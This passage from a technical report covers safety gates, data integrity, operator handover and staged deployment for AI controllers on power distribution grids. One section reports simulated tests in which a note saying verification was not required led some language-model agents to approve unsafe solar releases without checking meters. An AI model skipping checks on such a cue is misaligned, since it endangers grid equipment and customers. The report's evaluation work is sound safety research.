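Several obvious remedies failed. Lowering the limit by half a point still let through 71% of unsafe requests and rejected 51% of safe ones. Lowering it by a full point rejected every safe request, because all of them were within a point of the limit. Reading the solar plants' voltages a second time hardly helped, because the readings came from the same compromised service.

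Independent evidence worked much better, but only when the gate used it in the right way. Xia gave the gate voltage readings from four smart meters that did not depend on the solar plants' cloud service. Comparing these readings with the state estimate still let through 58% of unsafe requests. Using them to recalculate the voltage after the release cut this to 3.2%. The gate approved only if

$$y + \Delta \hat v \le V_{\max}$$

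at every chosen meter, where y is the meter's own reading and Δv̂ is the predicted rise.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose false data have lowered the estimate to 103.0% when the true voltage is 103.5%. A meter reading of 103.5% differs from the estimate by half a point, which could be ordinary meter error, so comparing the two raises no alarm. But adding the predicted rise of 1.8 points to the meter reading gives 105.3%, and the gate blocks the release.

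The gate should read the meters where the action will raise the voltage most. If it instead chose meters where it expected the highest voltage, false data could steer it to the wrong ones. It should calculate the rise from the settings the utility sent to the plants, not from what the plants report.

Xia's full design adds a small trial step. The gate releases half or a quarter of the requested power, measures the change in voltage, and approves the rest only if the change matches the prediction. With this step, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.3%), and none of the approved requests exceeded the limit by more than half a point.

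Xia compared a gate that uses the four meter readings directly with one that adds them to the state estimate, setting both to reject about the same share of safe requests. Xia's direct gate approved 8% of unsafe requests, and the other approved 32%. The estimate blends the correct readings with the false ones, and adding the four readings moved it only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. Attacks tailored to each gate got 20% of unsafe requests past Xia's gate and 78% past the other.

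This protection also caused the gate to reject the 22% of safe requests mentioned earlier. Most of them were so close to the limit that a small meter error decided the outcome. Reading more meters reduces unsafe approvals but causes the gate to reject more safe requests. With sixteen meters, the gate approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones. More accurate meters lower both percentages.

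Xia suggests running the check only on requests with a small predicted margin, since it rejects almost nothing further from the limit. That would save time, but false data can make the predicted margin look larger than it is. A utility that follows this advice should set the threshold for skipping the check well above the error that false data could plausibly introduce.

### When the records are wrong

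The same study covers ordinary mistakes in records and settings. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each gate approved.

| What was wrong | Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | Gate with separate meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar telemetry falsified | 95% | 3% |
| Solar plant recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
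| Voltage regulator's position misreported by one step | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Capacitor bank on but recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
| Section moved to another supply but recorded as normal | 0% | 0% |

The bad-data tests caught the last two errors, which are large enough to contradict the measurements. But under the wrong switch record, the ordinary gate also rejected every safe request, and it would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

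Wrong phase records are harder to guard against because the utility's records also list which phase each smart meter is on, so the same mistake can affect both the prediction and the choice of meter. In the earlier example, the gate would read a meter on phase A, add 1.8 points to 103.0% and approve.

The trial step can reveal errors in the model. If the gate releases half the power and the voltage on phase A barely changes instead of rising by the predicted 0.9 points, something in the model is wrong. In Xia's tests, rechecking the claim cut unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%, the trial alone cut them to 21%, and both together cut them to 12%. Many of the remaining errors got through because the gate had room only for a quarter-size trial, which made the discrepancy hard to distinguish from meter noise.

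Record errors may cause more harm than attacks in ordinary service because they are always present, even though attacks produce the most alarming figures. If 2% of solar plants have the wrong phase in the records, a request that covers five plants has an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including at least one plant with a wrong record.

These results carry over only partly to FLISR. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for releasing solar power but too slow for a restoration that should finish in under a minute. FLISR needs separate measurements that arrive continuously, such as the current at feeder B's breaker. A tie switch also cannot close halfway. The controller could instead restore one small section and check the current before adding the next, but even a small section may contain the fallen line. Restoring in steps can therefore catch wrong loads and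 ratings, but it should never be used to test whether a line is safe to energise.

### Language-model agents and the meters

Language-model agents did much better than the ordinary gate, although Xia had expected them to fail like it because their tools showed them the same false estimate. Xia ran three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, through 1,500 episodes based on 150 simulated cases. The agents could also read smart meters and make a trial release, but nothing required them to. With no gate and no instructions to verify, they read meters in 89 to 100% of episodes. None of the 174 unsafe requests they handled under falsified telemetry ended in a voltage violation, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every one.

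However, this checking was easy to disrupt. When the request came with a note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them at the place where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. With wrong phase records and no note, Haiku caused violations in four of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet in one and Opus in none.

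Putting the checking rules in the prompt did not clearly reduce violations. With the rules in the prompt and wrong phase records, Haiku committed one violation, Sonnet four and Opus two, and differences this small could be chance. When Xia applied the gate to decisions the agents had made without the rules, the gate removed seven violations and added none.

The agents were also cautious. In safe cases with honest data, they released 68 to 76% of the requested power, compared with 96% for the trusting script combined with Xia's gate.

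In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When its use was optional, Haiku still used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the violations came from actions the gate had wrongly approved. A script that never used the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional. When it was compulsory, the script caused none, but it also released no power. Enforcement protects the grid against a controller that skips the gate, but it cannot make up for errors in the gate's checks.

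These tests used one feeder, one company's models, and tools that Xia designed. The main experiment included at most 29 unsafe requests per model in each condition. The results are good evidence that an agent should have access to independent measurements, but they are not enough to justify relying on the agent to use them.

### How exposed grid data are

Utilities get much of their data about small solar plants through manufacturers' cloud services, and researchers keep finding serious flaws in these services. The security company Forescout (2025) reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of the ten largest makers of solar inverters, the devices that convert solar power to alternating current. Some let an attacker take control of inverters. All three manufacturers have fixed the reported problems. Of 93 vulnerabilities in solar power systems that others had disclosed earlier,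 80% were of high or critical severity.

According to *Sungrow web portal full disclosure* (Pasman, 2026), a flaw in Sungrow's web portal let outsiders obtain data from other customers' inverters and potentially manipulate them.

*Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports a separate flaw that gave a security researcher administrator access to Sungrow's cloud. About 470,000 European installations were connected to it, and in late August their live output was 17.59 gigawatts. Grid operators in continental Europe hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. Sungrow fixed the flaw within a day and said its internal findings showed that no one else had exploited it. An intruder with that access could have stopped plants and replaced their internal software, and could probably have changed the data they reported.

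Other systems are exposed through poor configuration. Casey (2026), in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*, reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the company Modat found 7,942 solar power systems in Europe that anyone could reach over the internet. The researchers call this a lower bound. The count includes single devices as well as software for whole solar parks, and a reachable system is not necessarily easy to break into.

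On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber-security team, found that the farms kept generating but grid operators could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. A learned controller would have lost data from all these sites at once. If it had kept using the last values it received, its picture of the grid would have become increasingly false.

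*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and six other government bodies, describes attacks on industrial controllers in several US sectors, including energy. The attackers manipulated data on control-room displays, and a few of the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

None of these accounts describes an attacker feeding false data to a state estimator and thereby causing automatic equipment to take a harmful action. The evidence shows that attackers can reach the relevant systems and have falsified displays, but the full sequence in Xia's study has happened only in simulation.

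### Why separate programs can fail together

A common-cause failure is one in which a single fault defeats several protections at once. It undermines the earlier calculation that multiplied error rates of 1 in 100 for the controller and the gate to get 1 in 10,000. Suppose that in 1 sequence in 1,000 a wrong record misleads both. The combined rate is then about

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{11}{10\,000}$$

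or eleven times the rate the utility was counting on.

Having different teams write the controller and the gate helps less than one might expect. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than if their failures had been independent. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for everyone, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. They may also work from the same faulty specification. In grid software, a shared power-flow solver or set of ratings can also make the controller and the gate fail together, even if the rest of their code is different.

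The Polish attack shows that equipment at many sites can share a weakness. The farms used similar devices, many of which still had the manufacturer's default login details. Thirty farms with separate owners would still have appeared independent.

A communication link can also be less isolated than it looks. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a related attack on a plant that supplied heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers got in from a wind farm, through a private cellular network that a grid operator used to communicate with equipment at both sites. The network allowed its devices to connect to one another, a configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. The attack stopped a steam turbine, but the plant's staff restored operation before customers lost heat or electricity.

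CERT Polska advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted. A utility that wants to use smart meters to check solar telemetry should therefore trace both signals all the way to the gate. If they pass through the same cellular network or the same server, an attacker could falsify both with one intrusion.

How independent two data sources are also depends on the threat. In Xia's study, querying the solar plants again was useless when an attacker had compromised their cloud service. When the only problem was a wrong utility record, the plants' own readings were genuine and nearly as useful as those from the smart meters.

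### Checking sources, records and conflicts

An assessor can begin by making one list of every input to the controller and another of every input to the gate. Each list also includes the device that produced each input, the network and companies that carried it, and the records needed to interpret it. Any item on both lists is a possible common cause of failure. The table applies this method to restoration and solar release.

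| Input | Separate evidence to look for | What to do if the sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault location | The relay's estimate of distance to the fault; reports from the public or crews | Keep every suspected section isolated and call the operator |
| Switch position | Voltage and current on both sides of the switch | Treat the line as live for people's safety, and do not restore through the switch |
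| Load on the healthy feeder | Current at the feeder's own breaker | Use the higher figure |
| Voltage near a solar plant | Smart meters on a different network | Keep the plant curtailed |
| Phase, rating or impedance | Site inspection; patterns in past measurements | Block actions that depend on the record until someone corrects it |

Records need regular audits because the gate cannot repair them during a fault. *A Novel Data Segmentation Method for Data-driven Phase Identification* (2021) points out that a distribution network has too many transformers and customers for staff to check every entry by hand. *Low Voltage Customer Phase Identification Methods Based on Smart Meter Data* (2022) notes that customers' phase information is often missing.

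Smart meters are a practical way to audit phase records. Voltages on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, so software can group meters by their voltage history and compare the groups with the records. The 2022 comparison found that voltage data generally identified phases better than power data from meters of the same accuracy. *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022) tested this type of method on real feeders, and on one of them its results matched the utility's labels in 31 of 33 cases. Inspectors can then visit only the few sites where the groups and the records disagree.

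The audit should start with the records where errors could do the most harm. These include the ratings of feeders that receive transferred load, the positions of tie switches and the phases of large solar plants. Auditors should also check a random sample of entries that the software did not flag, so that the utility can estimate how many errors the software missed. Each repair or new connection can introduce another mistake, so the affected records need checking again before the controller relies on them.

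When sources conflict, a majority vote is unreliable because three readings from one manufacturer's cloud are effectively one source, yet they may outvote an accurate meter. For most actions, the utility can instead use the reading that makes the action look more dangerous. This rule fails when not acting is also dangerous. For example, if one source shows a line at 120% of its rating and another shows 90%, the controller could reduce solar output, which is easy to reverse, but should ask an operator before it disconnects customers.

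An unexplained conflict should also prompt an investigation. During maintenance at the Polish heat plant, staff first took the shutdown for a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska investigated the shutdown as a possible attack only because it knew of the other incidents that day. A utility could suspend the controller's authority over any action that depends on a disputed source until someone explains the discrepancy.

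An attacker could also exploit that precaution by deliberately creating conflicts to switch the automation off. The fallback must therefore work without the disputed source. Relays that act on current and voltage at their own terminals would keep working, but programmed FLISR that reads the same falsified measurements would not.

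## Planning the handover to people

Many industrial processes can stop safely when their controller fails, but a grid usually can't. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) distinguishes processes that are simple and cheap to shut down from those that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight.

Suppose a controller fails while restoring feeder A, either before closing the tie or after closing it at 4 p.m. Leaving the switches alone is wrong in both cases. If the tie is still open, the last section, which may include a hospital running on its own generators, stays without power until a switch is closed. If the tie is already closed, the load on feeder B rises from 550 A to 616 A by 6 p.m., above its 600 A rating, unless a switch is opened.

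### Choosing a fallback

A utility has four common fallbacks. It can hold the present state, leaving every switch and setting unchanged until the problem clears. It can return control to fixed-rule FLISR. It can lock out switching, so that the equipment rejects all automatic switching commands until a person resets it. Or it can call an operator. Protection relays keep working in every case.

| Failure | Fallback | Reason |
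|---|---|---|
| The controller crashes or answers too late, but measurements are sound | Fixed-rule FLISR | The switches and sensors it needs still work |
| The controller stops partway through a sequence | Hold, confirm every switch position, then fixed-rule FLISR or an operator | FLISR may assume a starting arrangement that no longer exists |
| Measurements are missing or contradictory | Hold and call an operator | FLISR would act on the same bad data |
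| Switches move without a valid command | Lock out switching and call an operator | The next command may come from an intruder |
| An overload is growing and measurements are sound | Make a preset reduction, then call an operator | Holding lets the equipment heat up |

The preset reduction in the last row is a fifth fallback. It might reopen a tie, cut solar output or disconnect an agreed block of customers. A full lockout would prevent this reduction, and protection would not clear a 616 A overload on Feeder B because the relay there does not trip until 800 A. Unless the utility suspects an intruder, it may be better to lock out only the commands that close switches.

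Holding is safer if the utility has prepared substitutes for missing data. PJM's *Manual 03* (2026) gives a working example for line ratings that change with the weather. If the live ratings fail, the line's owner has five minutes to report the problem and propose interim ratings, such as the last good set or a forecast. The owner must also keep a table of backup ratings.

Unlike the other fallbacks, calling an operator does not put the grid into a particular state. The grid stays as the controller left it until the operator acts, so the utility needs to know how long that is tolerable.

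### A time budget for an overloaded line

For a person to be a real backup, the stages of a handover must fit within the time T that the equipment can tolerate:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{grasp}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{switch}} \le T$$

Transmission operators publish values for T. When the flow on a line exceeds its emergency rating, PJM normally allows 15 minutes to correct it, by disconnecting customers if necessary. Above a higher limit, the load-dump rating, PJM allows five minutes. ISO New England's *Operating Procedure No. 19* (2025) also uses 15-minute and five-minute ratings. NYISO's *Transmission Facility Ratings* permits a 15-minute rating that already shortens the equipment's life.

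The budget below compares an attentive operator with one who has lost track of the grid while the automation ran it.

| Stage | Attentive operator | Operator who has lost track |
|---|---|---|
| Controller detects the overload and gives up | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Operator grasps the situation | 2 | 15 |
| Operator chooses and checks a remedy | 5 | 10 |
| Line's owner starts disconnecting customers | 5 | 5 |
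| Total | 14 | 33 |

Three of these rows have some basis in published figures, and the others are assumptions. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. The five and ten minutes for choosing a remedy are roughly how long the fastest and slowest first attempts took without AI help in a control-room pilot described below. Those times include some time spent understanding the problem, so the totals may be a little high. The last row is the time PJM gives a line's owner to begin disconnecting customers after an unplanned instruction.

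The attentive operator meets the 15-minute limit with one minute to spare, but the other is 18 minutes late. An operator can "buy time", as Bainbridge puts it, with a response practised so often that it needs little thought. If understanding the situation and choosing a preset block of customers took a minute each, the total would fall to nine minutes.

Nine minutes still exceeds the five-minute limit. That limit includes some margin, since PJM teaches its operators that a line at its load-dump rating should not trip for 15 minutes. But a line above that rating heats faster, and the handover plan should not rely on the margin.

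Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 shows how a handover can run out of time even without AI. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, a Swiss line tripped at 03:01 and overloaded a second one. Experts later calculated that the second line could tolerate the overload for about 15 minutes. A manual attempt to reclose the first line failed at 03:08. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre phoned Rome to ask for a 300 MW cut in imports, which took effect at 03:21. The cut was too small, and the second line tripped at 03:25. Italy separated from the European grid about 12 seconds later.

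The Swiss centre had one operator on shift, and the operators did not know about the 15-minute limit. They also requested the wrong remedy, a cut less than a tenth of the roughly 3,500 MW that pumps at Italian storage plants were drawing. The prepared response was to stop those pumps. An alarm that hands control to a person should therefore show how long the grid can stay as it is, which remedy engineers have prepared and how large it needs to be.

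ISO New England requires operators to act before a contingency happens if studies show that they could not bring a line's flow down within 15 minutes of it. A utility could apply the same rule to a learned controller, loading the equipment more lightly or installing an automatic fallback if drills show that the handover takes too long. Some failures leave no time for any handover. In the Wyoming disturbance, for example, the second line tripped within 0.4 seconds. Bainbridge argues that nobody should build a process if it can fail too fast for people to respond, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

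### How supervision affects attention and skill

The 33-minute case matters because, as *Ironies of Automation* gives reasons to expect, operators won't always stay attentive. The five-page paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. And people usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

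Operators also have difficulty checking a controller that is faster than they are and considers more variables than they can. They cannot follow its decisions as it makes them, so they can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, volunteers chose driving routes with a computer adviser that had varying amounts of control, and the adviser then failed. Volunteers who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost track less. In a later experiment with a simulated control task, Endsley and David Kaber found that people recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out some of the actions themselves. These experiments show that attention can fade within a session, but they don't measure how much skill a professional loses over years.

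Studies with grid operators are scarcer and smaller. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a neural network that recommends how to deal with contingencies. The test took place in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The one participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-bus network, with and without the tool, over three partial days.

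Without the tool, first attempts took between 289 and 605 seconds. With it, the participant was slower in four scenarios and faster in three, and one of the faster results came from remembering the solution. The tool had no statistically significant effect on completion time. In five scenarios the participant trusted it less than the written procedures on every measure. The tool identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often, as the participant solved every scenario without disconnecting any.

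The participant also made a mistake that the tool did not cause. In one scenario, they found a solution that removed every violation, but left out a step when applying it because they thought fewer actions would be enough, and the violations returned. The study involved only one person working on an unfamiliar network, so we can't infer from it what operators in general would do. Wenskovitch and colleagues present the work mainly as a demonstration of their method. The study also tested advice rather than automatic control, so it did not measure how well someone takes over after months of watching an automatic system.

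Recent work has not filled that gap. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines but leaves them in full control, so experience with it cannot show how operators would take over from an autonomous controller.

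*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment in a simulated chemical-plant control room. Its 92 participants worked in four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, including an AI assistant for one group. A similar design could test grid handovers, but the participants would need to be working operators. Those in the chemical-plant study were 25 years old on average, and only some knew control-room work.

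Even 23 people per group is a small number for this purpose. By a standard rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups of size n has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{16}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{23}} \approx 0.83$$

standard deviations. If takeover times typically varied by three minutes, the study would reliably detect a difference of about two and a half minutes. That is more than the attentive operator's whole margin in the time budget.

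### When automation helps the operator

Automation also relieves overloaded operators. Suppose a storm causes 30 faults on a utility's feeders and one operator needs five minutes for each, or two and a half hours in total. If the controller handled 25 of them, the other five would take 25 minutes, and the operator could spend more time thinking about each.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made performance worse when the automation failed. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite it for the finding that automation errors do the most harm at the highest levels of automation. A utility therefore can't use better everyday results to dismiss operators' loss of attention, because the same system can produce both.

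How much the system relieves operators also depends on how they use it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer help made results worse, because operators still made every decision and then had to check the computer too. Something similar may have happened in the grid pilot, where the participant reported that interpreting the tool's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. A controller that handles some faults completely will probably relieve operators more than one that requires them to review everything.

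### Keeping people able to take over

Operators get less practice as the controller successfully handles more faults. Suppose ten operators share 200 restoration sequences a year, so each handles 20. If a controller then takes over 190 of them, each operator handles one a year on average, and it will often be a difficult one. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

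As one remedy, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that is impossible. A utility could send one fault in ten to an operator, which would give each of the ten operators two more restorations a year. If each one left 500 customers without power for an extra five minutes, this would add 50,000 customer minutes of interruption a year. For faults affecting hospitals, the utility should still use whichever method is faster.

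Two extra restorations are not much practice, so most of it will have to come from drills. A simple simulator can teach how a feeder behaves, but practising fast reactions requires a realistic one. Some drills should begin with the controller already off. In others it should fail without warning partway through a sequence, because the people taking over will need to find out what it has already done. Drills should also include unfamiliar faults. Bainbridge points out that it makes little sense to train people only to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that variability is an asset on which most human-factors solutions depend.

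Experienced staff are important for this training, but Picault and Goubet (2026) write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that expert operators face growing workloads and have little capacity to mentor newcomers. Picault and Goubet suggest that AI assistants could help people learn the simulation tools, but do not measure whether this works. An assistant that always supplies the answer might reduce the practice trainees need.

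Displays can help operators grasp a situation faster. A useful display would show what the controller is about to do, why, and what will happen if nobody acts. It also needs to show how much further the controller can adjust. For example, a controller may hold a feeder's voltage at 104.9% by making solar plants absorb more and more reactive power. The voltage looks steady until the plants reach their limit, and then it rises quickly. Bainbridge calls this camouflaging a failure, and recommends that automatic systems also watch for unusual trends and fail obviously.

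Early warning is probably the easiest remedy for problems that develop slowly. In the feeder B example, load rises by 66 A in two hours, which uses up the 50 A margin in about an hour and a half. A controller that called the operator at 4 p.m., when its forecast first showed the overload, would give 90 minutes' notice, while one that waited until load reached the 600 A limit would give none. Forecasts cannot give notice of a sudden loss of equipment, and too many early warnings would teach operators to ignore them.

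Little is known about how well any of these remedies works on a grid. The experiments by Endsley and Kaber support keeping people involved in carrying out actions, but there doesn't seem to be a published trial showing how much drills or better displays improve grid operators' takeovers. A utility should measure this itself by timing unannounced handovers in a simulator. It should base its time budget on the slowest results and repeat the tests as operators get used to the controller.

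### Restarting after a full blackout

After a full blackout, people may have to restore the grid without the controller, measurements or phones. They start with power stations that need no outside supply, often hydroelectric ones, or with power from a neighbouring grid. They then energise a path to other power stations, reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance, and join the separate islands.

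A small island reacts strongly to each block. Many generators have a 5% droop setting, which means that frequency falls by 5% as output rises from zero to full. On a 50-hertz grid supplied by one 100 MW station, reconnecting 10 MW lowers the settled frequency by

$$\Delta f = 0.05 \times 50 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.25 \text{ hertz}$$

and the first dip is deeper. On a national grid, the same block would have no noticeable effect. A controller trained only on the normal grid would have learned the wrong response.

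Ordinary self-healing equipment can also interfere with restoration. Some tie reclosers close automatically after about a minute if they detect voltage on only one side. When an operator energises one 10 MW feeder, such a device could connect a second, raising the load to 20 MW and increasing the frequency drop to half a hertz. The extra power that customers draw after an outage would make the drop larger. The restoration plan should therefore require automatic closing to be locked out on all such devices, including those that work without communications, before anyone energises the first line.

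The longer an outage lasts, the more likely the control room is to lose data from substations. After the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator said that all substations had power by 04:00, about 15 and a half hours after the collapse, according to EIC (2026), a body of industrial engineers in Catalonia. If a substation's backup battery lasted eight hours, the control room could lose contact with it halfway through such a restoration. Staff would then need printed switching plans, radios that work without the grid, and authority to act on site. The controller should not treat a substation that has stopped sending data as if it were still in its last reported state.

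*Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) describes the regulator's report on how Spain restored power, dated 30 September 2026 and based on inspections of nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. The regulator judged the recovery "swift and effective" but warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process. Some power stations in the plan were unavailable when the operator needed them, so it had to use others. The regulator wants closer monitoring of these stations and better coordination of their planned outages.

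If a plan needs five stations and each is available 90% of the time, all five are available only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming their outages are independent. Maintenance at several stations in the same season could lower that figure. A plan therefore needs alternatives for each station, and operators need to practise using them.

After Italy's 2003 blackout, UCTE called for binding restoration plans, with joint simulation, training and evaluation by everyone involved. The whole mainland did not have power again until 17:00, and Sicily not until 21:40. UCTE judged that restoration might have been faster if more power stations had been able to start unaided or keep themselves running after disconnection. Countries can still fall behind on planning. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened proceedings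 against Spain on 1 October 2026 for not updating its blackout response plan, which was due in January.

A utility can test a country's blackout recovery plan only in parts, because it cannot black out the whole country. It can start each station without outside power, energise an isolated line from that station, and run a control-room exercise with the state estimate and the phones switched off. The learned controller should be off for at least some of these exercises.

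The utility also has to decide when to give the controller its authority back. After a blackout, the network may be in an arrangement that nobody has approved, with temporary relay settings and switches that staff moved by hand. A person should check the network model against the equipment and confirm that the tags are up to date, then re-enable the controller one feeder at a time.

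## Deploying in stages and making the safety case

A new controller should gain its authority in steps. Utilities have already done this with automation that doesn't use AI. Huntsville's scheme issued reports before it operated any switch, and NSTAR moved to fully automatic FLISR partway through its project.

### Five stages

The table sets out five stages for a utility with 500 feeders and 200 restoration sequences a year. The thresholds are illustrative, and each utility would have to choose its own.

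| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What to measure | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the controller plans, but no command reaches a switch | Hazard list, operating envelope, simulation results | Disagreements with operators or FLISR, late answers, missing data | Any plan that would energise a blocked section sends the controller back to the laboratory |
| Advice: an operator sees the plan and decides | A year of silent running, with every disagreement explained | Plans that operators reject; wrong plans that they miss in simulator drills | Operators miss more than 1 in 10 planted errors |
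| Veto period: the plan runs after 60 seconds unless an operator stops it | Verified gate, tested fallback, timed handovers | Share of plans that operators open in time; plans waiting at once | Operators leave more than 5% unopened |
| Acting alone on a few feeders | Audited records and protection studies for those feeders; an accepted safety case | Envelope breaches, gate rejections, results compared with FLISR | Any closure onto a damaged or tagged section, or an unexplained rise in rejections |
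| Wider use | The same studies for each new group of feeders; a tested fleet-wide cap | The same, plus the total load moved at once | One serious failure suspends every copy |

Silent running can cover every feeder without risk, so it should supply much of the evidence. But the controller's plans never take effect, so if it would have closed a tie switch that the operator left open, engineers can only simulate the result. They should also review a sample of the cases where the controller and the operator agreed, because both may have relied on the same wrong record.

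Real faults are too rare to test the controller fully. The utility can also simulate a fault on every feeder each day and have the controller plan a response using live measurements. This produces 182,500 plans a year, compared with 200 from real faults, and will expose stale data and slow responses. It reveals less about how the controller handles real damage, because simulated faults don't break sensors.

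At the advice stage, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the plans are good, because operators who trust the controller may accept a plan without checking it. Evaluators can measure this directly by planting wrong plans in simulator drills, but they should not do so on the live grid.

The trial on a few feeders produces little data. At 200 sequences a year across 500 feeders, ten average feeders would have four sequences a year between them and take 75 years to reach 300 clean sequences. Even 20 fault-prone feeders with two sequences a year each would need seven and a half years. This stage therefore can't establish a failure rate, but it can find problems that appear only when commands reach real equipment, such as a slow switch motor or a lost message. A utility could end the trial after certain events, for example one major storm, one summer peak and one failed communication link,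 rather than after a fixed period.

A cautious utility will choose trial feeders with accurate records, low fire risk and no hospital. That protects customers, but good results there aren't evidence that the AI is safe on a long rural line through forest. Wider use should begin with feeders that resemble the trial ones.

After deployment, the imaginary faults still provide an early warning. If the gate normally rejects 2% of plans, 500 plans a day produce about ten rejections. If the plans were independent, twenty or more rejections would occur by chance on only about one day in 300. The plans aren't fully independent, because they share the day's weather and data, so the utility should adjust this warning threshold using its silent-running record.

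Any operator on shift should be able to move the controller back a stage at once. Moving it forward again should require new evidence.

### Which changes reopen the evidence

All this evidence applies to one version of the controller on one configuration of the grid, and both will change. Change control is the procedure for deciding what to recheck when they do.

| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that can stand |
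|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network) | The controller's error count, from zero; any proof about the network | The gate's proof; protection studies |
| New prompt or tools for a language-model agent | The agent's error count, from zero | The gate's proof; protection studies |
| Vendor replaces the model or the power-flow solver | The controller's trials, plus the gate's tests if it uses the same solver | Proof of the gate's yes-or-no blocks |
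| Wider operating envelope | Worst-action studies, failure targets, handover times | Trials inside the old envelope |
| New line or tie switch | Load, voltage and protection studies for every new arrangement | Proof of the gate's yes-or-no blocks |
| New solar plant, battery or data centre | Contingency and protection studies; the response to voltage dips; a check that training covered such conditions | Evidence from unaffected feeders |
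| New relay settings, sensors or communications | Protection studies; the list of inputs that the controller and gate share | Proofs whose input ranges still hold |

A new prompt needs the same trials as new weights because changing one sentence can alter an agent's behaviour in situations that the editor never considered. Staff may overlook this and treat a prompt as documentation because anyone can edit it in a minute.

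A vendor can replace a hosted model without changing the product name, so the contract should freeze the version and require notice of any change. The utility can also check for changes by running 200 stored cases every night. If the controller always gives the same answer to the same input, it should return 200 identical plans each time, and a single difference would reveal a change. Language models usually include deliberate randomness, as CISA and its partners note in their guidance. Engineers would have to run each case several times on these models and look for a shift in how often each plan appears.

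An update can improve average performance and still break cases that used to work, as the 19 lost weeks in the transmission benchmark showed. The utility should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every new failure. Going back to the old version may also be unsafe if the grid has changed since engineers last tested that version.

Installing a security patch may invalidate months of trials, but delaying it leaves a known vulnerability open. The utility can install the patch immediately and return the controller to an advisory role, with programmed FLISR doing the switching, until tests of the patched controller are complete.

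Small changes also add up. Ten new solar plants may each be too small to trigger a study, yet together reverse the power flow on a feeder. Basing the trigger on the total change since the last study catches this, as does a full review every year.

### Records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision

In October 2026, an expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. This is one person's judgement, so it can't support a percentage. CISA's joint guidance also warns that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulation requires one.

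The expert's remark divides the task neatly, and each part needs different records.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did it read? | Every measurement with its time and quality flag; the state estimate; active tags and restrictions; the version of the network model |
| What did it do? | The proposed plan; each gate check with its numerical result; the command sent; the switch's response; anything an operator saw or did |
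| Why? | The exact version of the weights, prompt and envelope; randomness settings; every call to another program and its answer |

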